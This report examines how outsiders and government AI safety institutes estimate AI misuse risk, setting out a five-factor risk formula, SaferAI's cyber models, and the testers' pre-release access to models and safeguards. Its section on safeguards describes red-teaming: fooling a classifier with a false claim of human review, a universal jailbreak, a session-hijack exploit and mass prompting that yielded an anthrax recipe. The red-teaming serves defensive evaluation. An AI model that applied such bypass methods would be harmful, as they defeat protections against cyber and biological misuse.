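# Government AI safety institutes as partial insiders in estimating AI misuse risk

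## What is an estimate of AI misuse risk, and how do outsiders make one?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do damage. Governments and researchers worry most about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and about misuse of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Two government bodies have pre-deployment access to some of them, meaning the developer lets them test a model before releasing it. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was called CAISSI by November 2026.

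AI misuse risk is the likelihood and size of the harm from people deliberately using an AI model to do damage. An estimate of that risk puts figures on both and gives a range of uncertainty. One example is "a 5% chance next year of more than $1 billion in extra ransomware losses, though anything from 1% to 15% is plausible." Companies, governments and outside researchers all want to know how much more harm people will do if a company releases a particular model. Outside researchers can use only what developers, police forces and security firms publish.

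### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Most published evidence about dangerous AI consists of capability measurements, or test results that show what a model can do under stated conditions. In autumn 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles of the kind that security professionals solve in competitions. This score does not show how many criminals would use the model, whether Anthropic's filters would stop them, how closely a competition puzzle resembles a real company's network, or what a successful break-in costs the victim.

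Uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with working without it. It is a step closer to harm than capability is, since a model that recites instructions anyone can find in a library has a capability but gives no uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, so it costs far more than running a benchmark, and researchers do it much less often.

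Even so, developers have mostly based their safety policies on capability. A typical policy sets a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop a deployed model from helping with harm). Governments can set thresholds too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. They add that benchmarks test capabilities one at a time, whereas an attacker combines several against a particular victim. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises a more basic difficulty. To set a threshold for severe harm through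 cybercrime, someone has to decide how large a rise in cybercrime counts, such as 10%, and that requires an estimate of how much damage cybercrime already does.

### Five factors

A simple formula shows what stands between a capability and a harm:

extra harm per year = N × p × G × L × H

| Factor | Meaning | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attempts per year | Police and intelligence agencies, in part |
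| p | Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | Police and intelligence agencies, and firms that investigate attacks |
| G | Extra success the model gives, as a fraction of p | The developer, and testers the developer admits; others roughly, after release |
| L | Share of that help the safeguards let through | The developer |
| H | Harm per success | Anyone, roughly |

Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year, that one in ten succeeds, and that each success causes $1 million in harm. Without AI, the yearly harm is $10 million. A model that raises the success rate from 10% to 15% has a G of 0.5 and would add $5 million a year. If its safeguards block four-fifths of that help, L is 0.2 and the extra harm falls to $1 million.

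N and p are hard to estimate because attackers do not report their own activity. Police learn about them by seizing gangs' servers, intelligence agencies by spying, and the firms that clean up after break-ins from the cases they handle. For biological weapons, N is the number of groups trying, and estimating it is almost entirely a matter of intelligence gathering. G depends on both the AI model and its user, and a developer can measure it before anyone else by giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. Estimating L requires the developer's records of refused requests, flagged conversations and closed accounts. An outsider who breaks the safeguards can show that L is above zero, but not how often real criminals do the same. H is the most public of the five, since victims answer surveys, insurers count claims and historians have counted the dead of past epidemics.

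The formula simplifies by counting the model's help only as a higher success rate. AI may also draw in new attackers, speed up existing ones or make each success more damaging. If it raised the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success by half each, total harm would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, but the formula would give 1.5. The five-factor result is therefore closer to a lower bound when AI increases the number of attackers.

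### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

Outsiders estimate these factors from published benchmarks, incident records, developers' reports and expert judgement. A risk model built this way might be called a public-data model. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published nine such models for cyberattacks in December 2025, in a report by Murray and colleagues. They are among the first attempts to turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk in money.

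The team first chose attack scenarios to model, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. It ranked attackers on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). In the lowest-level scenario, an amateur hijacks a company's invoices by phishing. The middle scenarios cover data thieves who buy stolen passwords, brokers who steal passwords to sell, gangs that flood websites with traffic, and ransomware crews, modelled separately for small and large victims. The highest-level scenarios cover two kinds of sabotage against electricity companies and the theft of weapons designs by a state. The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to give more than negligible help. That was sensible for the purpose, but the nine scenarios are not a random sample of cybercrime, so a finding that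 AI raises risk in most of them partly reflects how the team picked them.

Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The first two together make N. To get the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue has 14 "tactics", among them Initial Access (getting in), Privilege Escalation (gaining administrator rights), Lateral Movement (spreading through the network) and Exfiltration (carrying data out). The team kept a tactic only if failing at it would sink the whole attack. Success then requires every remaining step, so the probabilities multiply:

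P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The small-company ransomware model, the only one that SaferAI published with its full workings, shows how much judgement goes into the baseline, meaning the risk without any real help from AI. It covers crews of about ten people who break in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copy a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. To count the crews, Murray and colleagues started from LockBit, a ransomware group that had 193 affiliates (crews or individuals) before law enforcement disrupted it in February 2024. They assumed that the three largest groups have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, which makes 700. They then assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person crews, that 40% of those target companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder use both theft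 and encryption, and that 29% of what is left get in through a software flaw. Their resulting estimate is ten crews, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

The team estimated the other inputs in a similar way. A crew's working hours suggested a ceiling of 150 attacks a year, the record of past successes suggested 350, and the team settled on 200. It judged that an SME could do little to stop the later steps of an attack, giving the attackers a 90% chance of collecting the data, 90% of keeping a hidden connection to their servers, and 80% of encrypting the systems. The remaining steps, such as getting in and spreading, bring the chance that the whole attack succeeds down to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom (30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000). Ten crews × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million comes to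 about $102 million a year.

Because the factors are multiplied together, uncertainty about any one of them carries over in proportion to the total. Varying only the number of crews, from 1 to 40, moves the estimate from about $10 million to about $410 million, before accounting for any effect of AI.

To account for AI, the team looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consist of multiple-choice questions or rely on another AI to mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Researchers can rank the tasks in both from easy to hard. For each factor, the team asked experts what the value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. It used BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting live software and Cybench for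 steps that involve cryptography. Some of the pairings are makeshift. Neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so Cybench's cryptography tasks stand in for it, on the argument that good encryption strengthens the attacker's bargaining position.

The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They worked on the small-company ransomware model in two rounds. The model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, with reasons. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lay between them. Between the rounds, the experts met online to discuss their differences, with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) chairing, before answering again.

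The quality of the answers varied. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability. The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as how many crews would exist, and their estimates of quantities diverged further as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The paper attributes some of this to probabilities being capped at 1, while head counts have no upper limit.

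The team could manage human estimates for only one scenario, using nine experts. For the other eight, it used simulated experts: five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to reason as a particular kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst or a threat-intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the output for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities were lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the increase in total risk estimated by the humans could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The results for the eight scenarios that only simulated experts estimated may therefore all be too low.

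Finally, the team fitted a probability distribution to every answer and drew samples from them, one expert at a time, to get a distribution for the yearly damage. For small-company ransomware, 100,000 samples from the simulated experts produced these figures:

| AI in attackers' hands | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
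| An AI that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high end is about 200 times the low end. The most likely value, $103 million, can't be compared with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long right tail. The closeness of the two numbers therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing. Murray and colleagues instead measure the effect of AI by the ratio of averages.

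By that measure, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in the amateur's phishing scheme. An AI that solved every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The ransomware models did not clearly show that AI lets crews move from small companies to large ones. Expected damage fell with late-2025 AI in two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowers the average of a lopsided distribution regardless of how AI affects the attack. The authors attribute the fall to these two causes, and I would not read much into it.

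The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and considers them more useful for comparing one risk with another. All four factors contributed to the spread in the totals to a similar degree, so knowing any one of them exactly would leave much of the uncertainty in place. Better information about AI models alone is therefore unlikely to settle the question.

### Asking for the answer directly

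A simpler method is to skip the steps and ask people for the final number. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to make predictions more accurate. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI passed certain tests.

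The median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 or more people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. This is a true risk estimate because it includes both a likelihood and a minimum size, but it rests on the judgement of a few dozen people.

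The survey also gives a rough idea of how much experts think precautions would reduce the risk. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The figure dropped to 0.4% with strong protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its refusals) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The precautions therefore cut the AI-driven increase from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, about a tenth of its original size. L could be higher than 0.1, because DNA screening is not one of the developer's safeguards and the developer's share of the reduction could be a good deal smaller.

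Most participants, though they knew the subject well, expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI's performance against the virologists was the only part of the problem that anyone could check.

In a later experiment, forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating how much AI would help. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the AI models of mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome beforehand. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI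 would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. Virologists' forecasts were further off than those of superforecasters.

Models that matched expert virologists on a written test thus gave beginners no measurable uplift in the laboratory, which illustrates the gap between capability and uplift. The trial had too few successes in either group to detect a modest effect, and it covered only models from mid-2025. When the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the estimate rose only to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that most of the risk does not come from novices who lack laboratory skill. The outbreak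 was defined to include accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, which may partly explain this view and means that the 0.3% is not an estimate of misuse alone.

An expert who gives a single number can allow for anything that seems relevant, including effects that multiplying a series of estimates would miss. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and their victims will then spend more on defence. But nobody can see which considerations shaped the number, and two experts may have quite different events in mind. Breaking the question into steps shows where experts disagree, but the answer then depends on which steps the modeller chose, and experts who agree on every step may still reject the total.

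*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes something from each approach. It splits the risk from self-spreading malicious software into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and adds a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters. When respondents supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-grade exploits, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

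### What the public data leave out

Outsiders lack some of the data they need to estimate each of the five factors. For N and p, the public record mostly covers crimes that succeeded, but estimating a success rate also requires data on failures. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little beyond their successes, victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and undetected attacks go unreported. They suggest that future work use more privileged incident data, such as that held by Google's threat-intelligence teams.

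To estimate G, outsiders have benchmark scores but no objective data connecting those scores to changes in real attacks. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people rather than machines). Controlled trials would be better, but they are expensive, and no one can run a realistic trial of a state's elite hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer. Trials also cover only existing models. The SaferAI team preferred benchmarks partly because experts can at least reason about a score that no model has reached yet.

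The gap is widest at L, because SaferAI left this factor out. Its models assume that attackers get the AI's full capability, as if L were 1, on the grounds that determined attackers could still break through the safeguards of frontier models in 2025. The assumption is close to true for models whose weights anyone can download and modify, but it could be badly wrong for a closed model. If a developer's safeguards stop four-fifths of the help attackers would get from the AI, an estimate of the harm AI adds will be five times too high, and an outsider has no way to tell.

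H looks more reliable by comparison, but mainly for ordinary events. Rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected damage and are hard to include in an average. The SaferAI models also hold defences constant while attackers improve, on the view that attackers adopt new tools faster. In *A Mythos moment?*, Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) judge that frontier models strengthen both attack and defence, at costs that may favour the attacker. Their judgement supports the direction of the assumption but doesn't show how large the error is.

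There are also harms for which this arithmetic fails. If nobody can carry out an attack today, then N or p is zero, and multiplying by any amount of uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant. In such cases an estimator has to guess the absolute number of future attempts and successes, with no baseline to scale up. Novices using biological weapons come close to being such a case.

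### Developer, institute, outsider

Some of the missing information exists but is confidential. The developer of an AI model can know the most about it. The developer can run the model without safeguards, designed those safeguards, and after release holds the records of who tried to get around them. An outsider who builds a risk model from public data can know the least, and has the developer's published reports, benchmark scores and whatever can be learned by using the product as a customer. A government institute with pre-deployment access falls between the two. It is a partial insider, meaning that it sees some of a developer's confidential information but not all of it, and is not free to publish what it sees.

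The order holds for G and L, the two factors that concern the AI model, but it may not hold for N and p. A developer knows about the attackers who use its own products and little about the rest, while an institute belongs to a government that also has police forces and intelligence agencies. The institute could therefore have information about N and p that no company has, but this depends on what those agencies share with it, just as its knowledge of G and L depends on what the developer chooses to show it.

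## What do the institutes see before a model is released?

Developers give UK AISI and the US centre pre-deployment access under voluntary agreements. In 2024 the institutes could use a nearly finished model for a short time. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving them unprotected versions of their models and details of their safeguards, and the companies' engineers spoke with the government testers weekly, or daily at busy times.

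### Which developers give access

UK AISI began earlier, reporting in February 2024, three months after its founding, that it had started testing advanced models before release. That April it agreed with its US counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models. The US centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft the same day. Its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, from December 2025, described two years of collaboration that included testing models.

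| Developer | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pre-release tests since 2024 at the latest; joint work on safeguards since May 2025 | Agreement since August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Pre-release tests since 2024 at the latest, with one reported exception in September 2026 | Agreement since August 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint work, including model tests, since about the end of 2023 | Agreement since May 2026 |
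| Microsoft | Collaboration on evaluations and safeguards since May 2026 | Agreement since May 2026 |
| xAI | No announced collaboration | Agreement since May 2026 |

An agreement with a developer doesn't cover every model. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute gets pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. It's unclear which smaller or specialised versions "core" excludes. The exception in the table is Claude Mythos 5.1, launched for approved partners on 1 September 2026. Anthropic reportedly gave it to US testers but withheld it from the British ones, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

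### Staff, money and number of tests

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The US centre will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the British budget is nearly nine times as large.

The UK institute has tested more than 30 models, and NIST put the US centre's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The counts aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations and NIST's figure seems to include assessments made after release. The institutes can do some of their work without the developer's permission. Both institutes assess Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, which they tested together in 2026.

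The US centre partly makes up for its small budget by drawing on staff from other agencies. Evaluators from elsewhere in government can join its tests, and experts from several agencies give it regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own role is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Classified tests therefore probably depend heavily on those agencies' staff and facilities. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House finalised a separate set of voluntary tests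 of models' hacking ability in August 2026.

UK AISI is part of a science ministry, but some of its employees come from British intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These people may know something about N and p that no developer does.

### What a developer hands over

#### An early version of the model

The model that the institutes test may not be the one that the developer releases. They may receive one or more checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. In 2026 it tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated corporate network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the older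 one in three, so testing only the older one would have understated the model's capability.

How long the institutes have access matters as much as which version of the model they get. The joint reports of 2024 describe only "a limited period" of access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK institute in October 2024, gives the time needed for different kinds of tests. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with some manual work, such as experts probing the model, take one to two weeks. The deepest tier, which can include studies of uplift in human volunteers, can take several weeks.

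The institute called these tiers an ideal that it was still working towards. They imply that a developer who allows two weeks in practice rules out the measurement most relevant to G. Active Site's trial with novices took eight weeks.

#### A version with safeguards reduced or removed

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. To find out, testers need either a way around the refusals or a version without them, often called "helpful-only". In 2024 the UK institute listed breaking safeguards among its methods for measuring a model's underlying abilities.

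Developers have since made this easier. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists helpful-only versions among the things it gave the British institute. By May 2026, NIST was reporting that developers "frequently" supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. NIST did not name the developers, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do this.

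#### Details of the safeguards

The institutes' view of the safeguards widened most in 2025. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen for attempts to jailbreak the model. It also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, its detailed rules on forbidden requests, and live access to the classifiers' scores for each message. Testers could therefore learn from how the score changed after each failed attempt, while an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal.

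OpenAI began a similar collaboration with UK AISI in May 2025, covering safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans accounts, so that testers could attack one component at a time. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

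With this access, government testers found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

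The US centre had less publicly described access from OpenAI. The centre got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the product worked, and then attacked the released version. It found two flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the AI, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Such findings are hard to convert into a value for L. OpenAI points out that real attackers can't see the monitors' output and can have their accounts banned. The testers can report how much skill a successful attack took, but not how many criminals would succeed.

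#### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can show a tester whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge, made a mistake or held back. Since 2025, OpenAI has let UK AISI testers read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations for misuse, so they can see why a monitor passed or blocked a message.

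Neither OpenAI's list nor Anthropic's includes access to the unedited reasoning of the model under test. UK AISI and Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share data and research chain-of-thought monitoring together, but this doesn't establish that testers can read each new model's reasoning before its release. The institutes do see what a model writes and does during their own tests, and they examine those transcripts closely.

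#### The developer's own test results

Little is on record about whether the institutes see developers' own test results. Anthropic gave both institutes its internal safeguards reports and the list of known weaknesses, which are results of a sort. OpenAI's list of what it shared includes nothing equivalent. Neither company mentions sharing unpublished measurements of dangerous capabilities, such as its own uplift trials. The 2024 joint reports rest on tests that the institutes ran themselves. Such tests help check the developer's claims, but an institute with two weeks would learn more if it could start from the developer's figures and look for mistakes in them.

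#### Staff to talk to

OpenAI's technical teams met UK AISI about once a week from May to August 2025, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers in response to what they found. Anthropic kept daily channels open with both institutes during critical phases, and said the relationship had grown from consultations into regular testing at several stages of a model's development. Conversation is probably the most underrated part of the institutes' access, because testers who can ask why a filter missed something spend less time guessing when their access period is short.

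### A test from start to finish

The best-documented early example is the joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. The US and UK institutes covered four areas: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests and compared methods and findings with the other during the work.

Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model look weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and test environments before running the full set of tests. Practice tasks should be separate from the real ones, because a team that tunes its prompts on the real tasks will overstate what the model can do. Staff then reviewed the results, fixed a few bugs in the tasks and wrote up their findings.

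For the hacking tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The institutes' program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, with a record of everything done so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action. The program ran that action as a command on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and Ghidra, which turns compiled software back into code a person can read.

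The institutes ran the same tests on several models that were already public, including the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. This comparison shows what a new model adds to the AI already available, which helps a developer decide whether to release it. G is a different comparison, between an attacker who has the model and one who doesn't.

The British testers tried both public jailbreaks and ones they had developed privately, and found that they could routinely get around the model's built-in protections. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. The institutes published them on 19 November, but the UK institute withheld its biology results.

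The test of OpenAI's o1 two months later followed the same order but went less smoothly. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors and ran the full set of tasks. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set again. A developer's own engineers would have known about these faults and might have had a better version to test.

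The early o1 also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version, and the institutes did not test its safeguards, so their work could inform G but not L. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US networks, read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The US side gave each model 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt.

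Both joint reports warn that the tests didn't cover all the factors needed to estimate the size and probability of a risk, and that users with more time would find ways to get more out of the models. The testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

By 2026 the tests had expanded from puzzles to whole networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the UK institute's tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike a puzzle, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for the player to find, and its design had gone through a security review of the kind a careful company might commission. The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra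 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Tests like this take up more of an access period than a set of puzzles does, because an agent may work for hours on each run. UK AISI has also found that measured capability changes when testers raise the limit on an agent's computing. A short access period or a low computing limit can therefore hide part of what a model can do, and can hide more as models become able to use the extra time.

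The gap between testing and publication varies. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before the model's release around the start of September 2026, and the Zero Energy results came out three months later.

The institute now tests safeguards alongside capabilities and keeps testing them after release. Its testers attack the safeguards, tell the company what worked, and attack again after the company changes them. In spring 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times. In another session they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. These exercises measure how much effort a skilled team needs to get past the safeguards, which is closer to L than a list of refused questions would be.

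### Institutes in other countries

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia, among others, have set up similar bodies, but the evidence that any of them sees frontier models before release is weak. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get it for testing.

The five institutes clearly share methods. All belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation practices. UK AISI's May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers best practice and research findings. Only the 2024 UK–US agreement also provides for sharing access to models. A Canadian or Japanese official who wants to know what an unreleased American model can do probably has to rely on the developer, or on whatever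 the UK and US are free to pass on.

### What the institutes are not known to see

#### Model weights

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among the things it has shared. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on new material, including harmful material. An institute can do some of this retraining without the weights if the developer offers it as a service, and a helpful-only version of the model shows roughly what an attacker could get by bypassing its refusals.

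The remaining gap is in G, for an attacker who steals the weights and adapts the model to a particular purpose. L would be 1 for this attacker, because most safeguards run on the developer's servers and do not come with the stolen weights. An estimate would also need the probability of theft, which depends on the developer's security.

#### How the developer trained the model

The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both statements can be true if "development approaches" refers mostly to safeguards, the only part of development that OpenAI and Anthropic describe sharing in detail.

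Training information bears on G in two ways. If a test's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, which would make its score overstate its ability. If the developer removed dangerous biology from the data, an estimator needs to know whether an attacker could put it back. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering the training data of protein models with public weights worked as a safeguard, but that retraining might undo it.

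#### Usage logs and account bans

None of the 2025 descriptions of these collaborations mentions records of what real customers ask or which accounts the developer has closed. The gap is mainly in L and, to a lesser extent, in N.

Testing can't replace these records. OpenAI said in 2025 that, towards the end of its work with UK AISI, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings in the monitoring system. OpenAI concluded that it would probably notice a real attacker and ban the account. That is plausible, but whether this would stop the attacker in time depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on warnings and how easily a banned user can return.

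The risk from jailbreaks depends on how many attempts an attacker gets as well as on the model's refusal rate. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. As a rough illustration, if each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI closes the account after three tries, the chance drops to about 23%. Only the developer's records show which case is closer to the truth.

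OpenAI also varies its safeguards by user, with stricter refusals and monitoring across several conversations for accounts it judges to be higher risk. A model may therefore have different values of L for different people. A government tester using a special account learns little about how OpenAI sorts its customers, or how often it mistakes a criminal for an ordinary user.

#### The version that reaches the public

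Both 2024 reports caution that an updated model might give different results. A developer can change the model and its filters after testing, and will often do so because of what the testers found. The institutes can test again after release, but until they do, their measurements of G and L may not apply to the current version. A public-data model starts later, but it can use the version of the AI that attackers have.

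#### Models that developers keep for themselves

The institutes see part of what developers keep internal. NIST says that the US centre's evaluations include unreleased leading models, and UK AISI has tested AI companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them. Neither institute is known to receive a list of every model that a developer has built, or to see each one when employees start using it. A developer may therefore know about a jump in G months before any government does. A model that only employees can use has few potential attackers, so N stays small unless someone steals the model or the developer sells it.

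## Who can grant, limit or withdraw the access?

An AI developer decides whether government testers see its unreleased models. No British or American law requires it to give them access, so it can refuse, allow only a short test or stop co-operating. The US government can also influence access, because the companies that own the leading models are American. In 2026 it got Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to limit the release of another, and reportedly asked developers not to share new models with the British institute before release.

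### The British memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three main developers in 2025. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), commits the two sides to continue their research collaboration, through UK AISI, on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. It doesn't mention testing before release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still. OpenAI and the government agree to work on understanding and reducing security risks, but say only that the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards.

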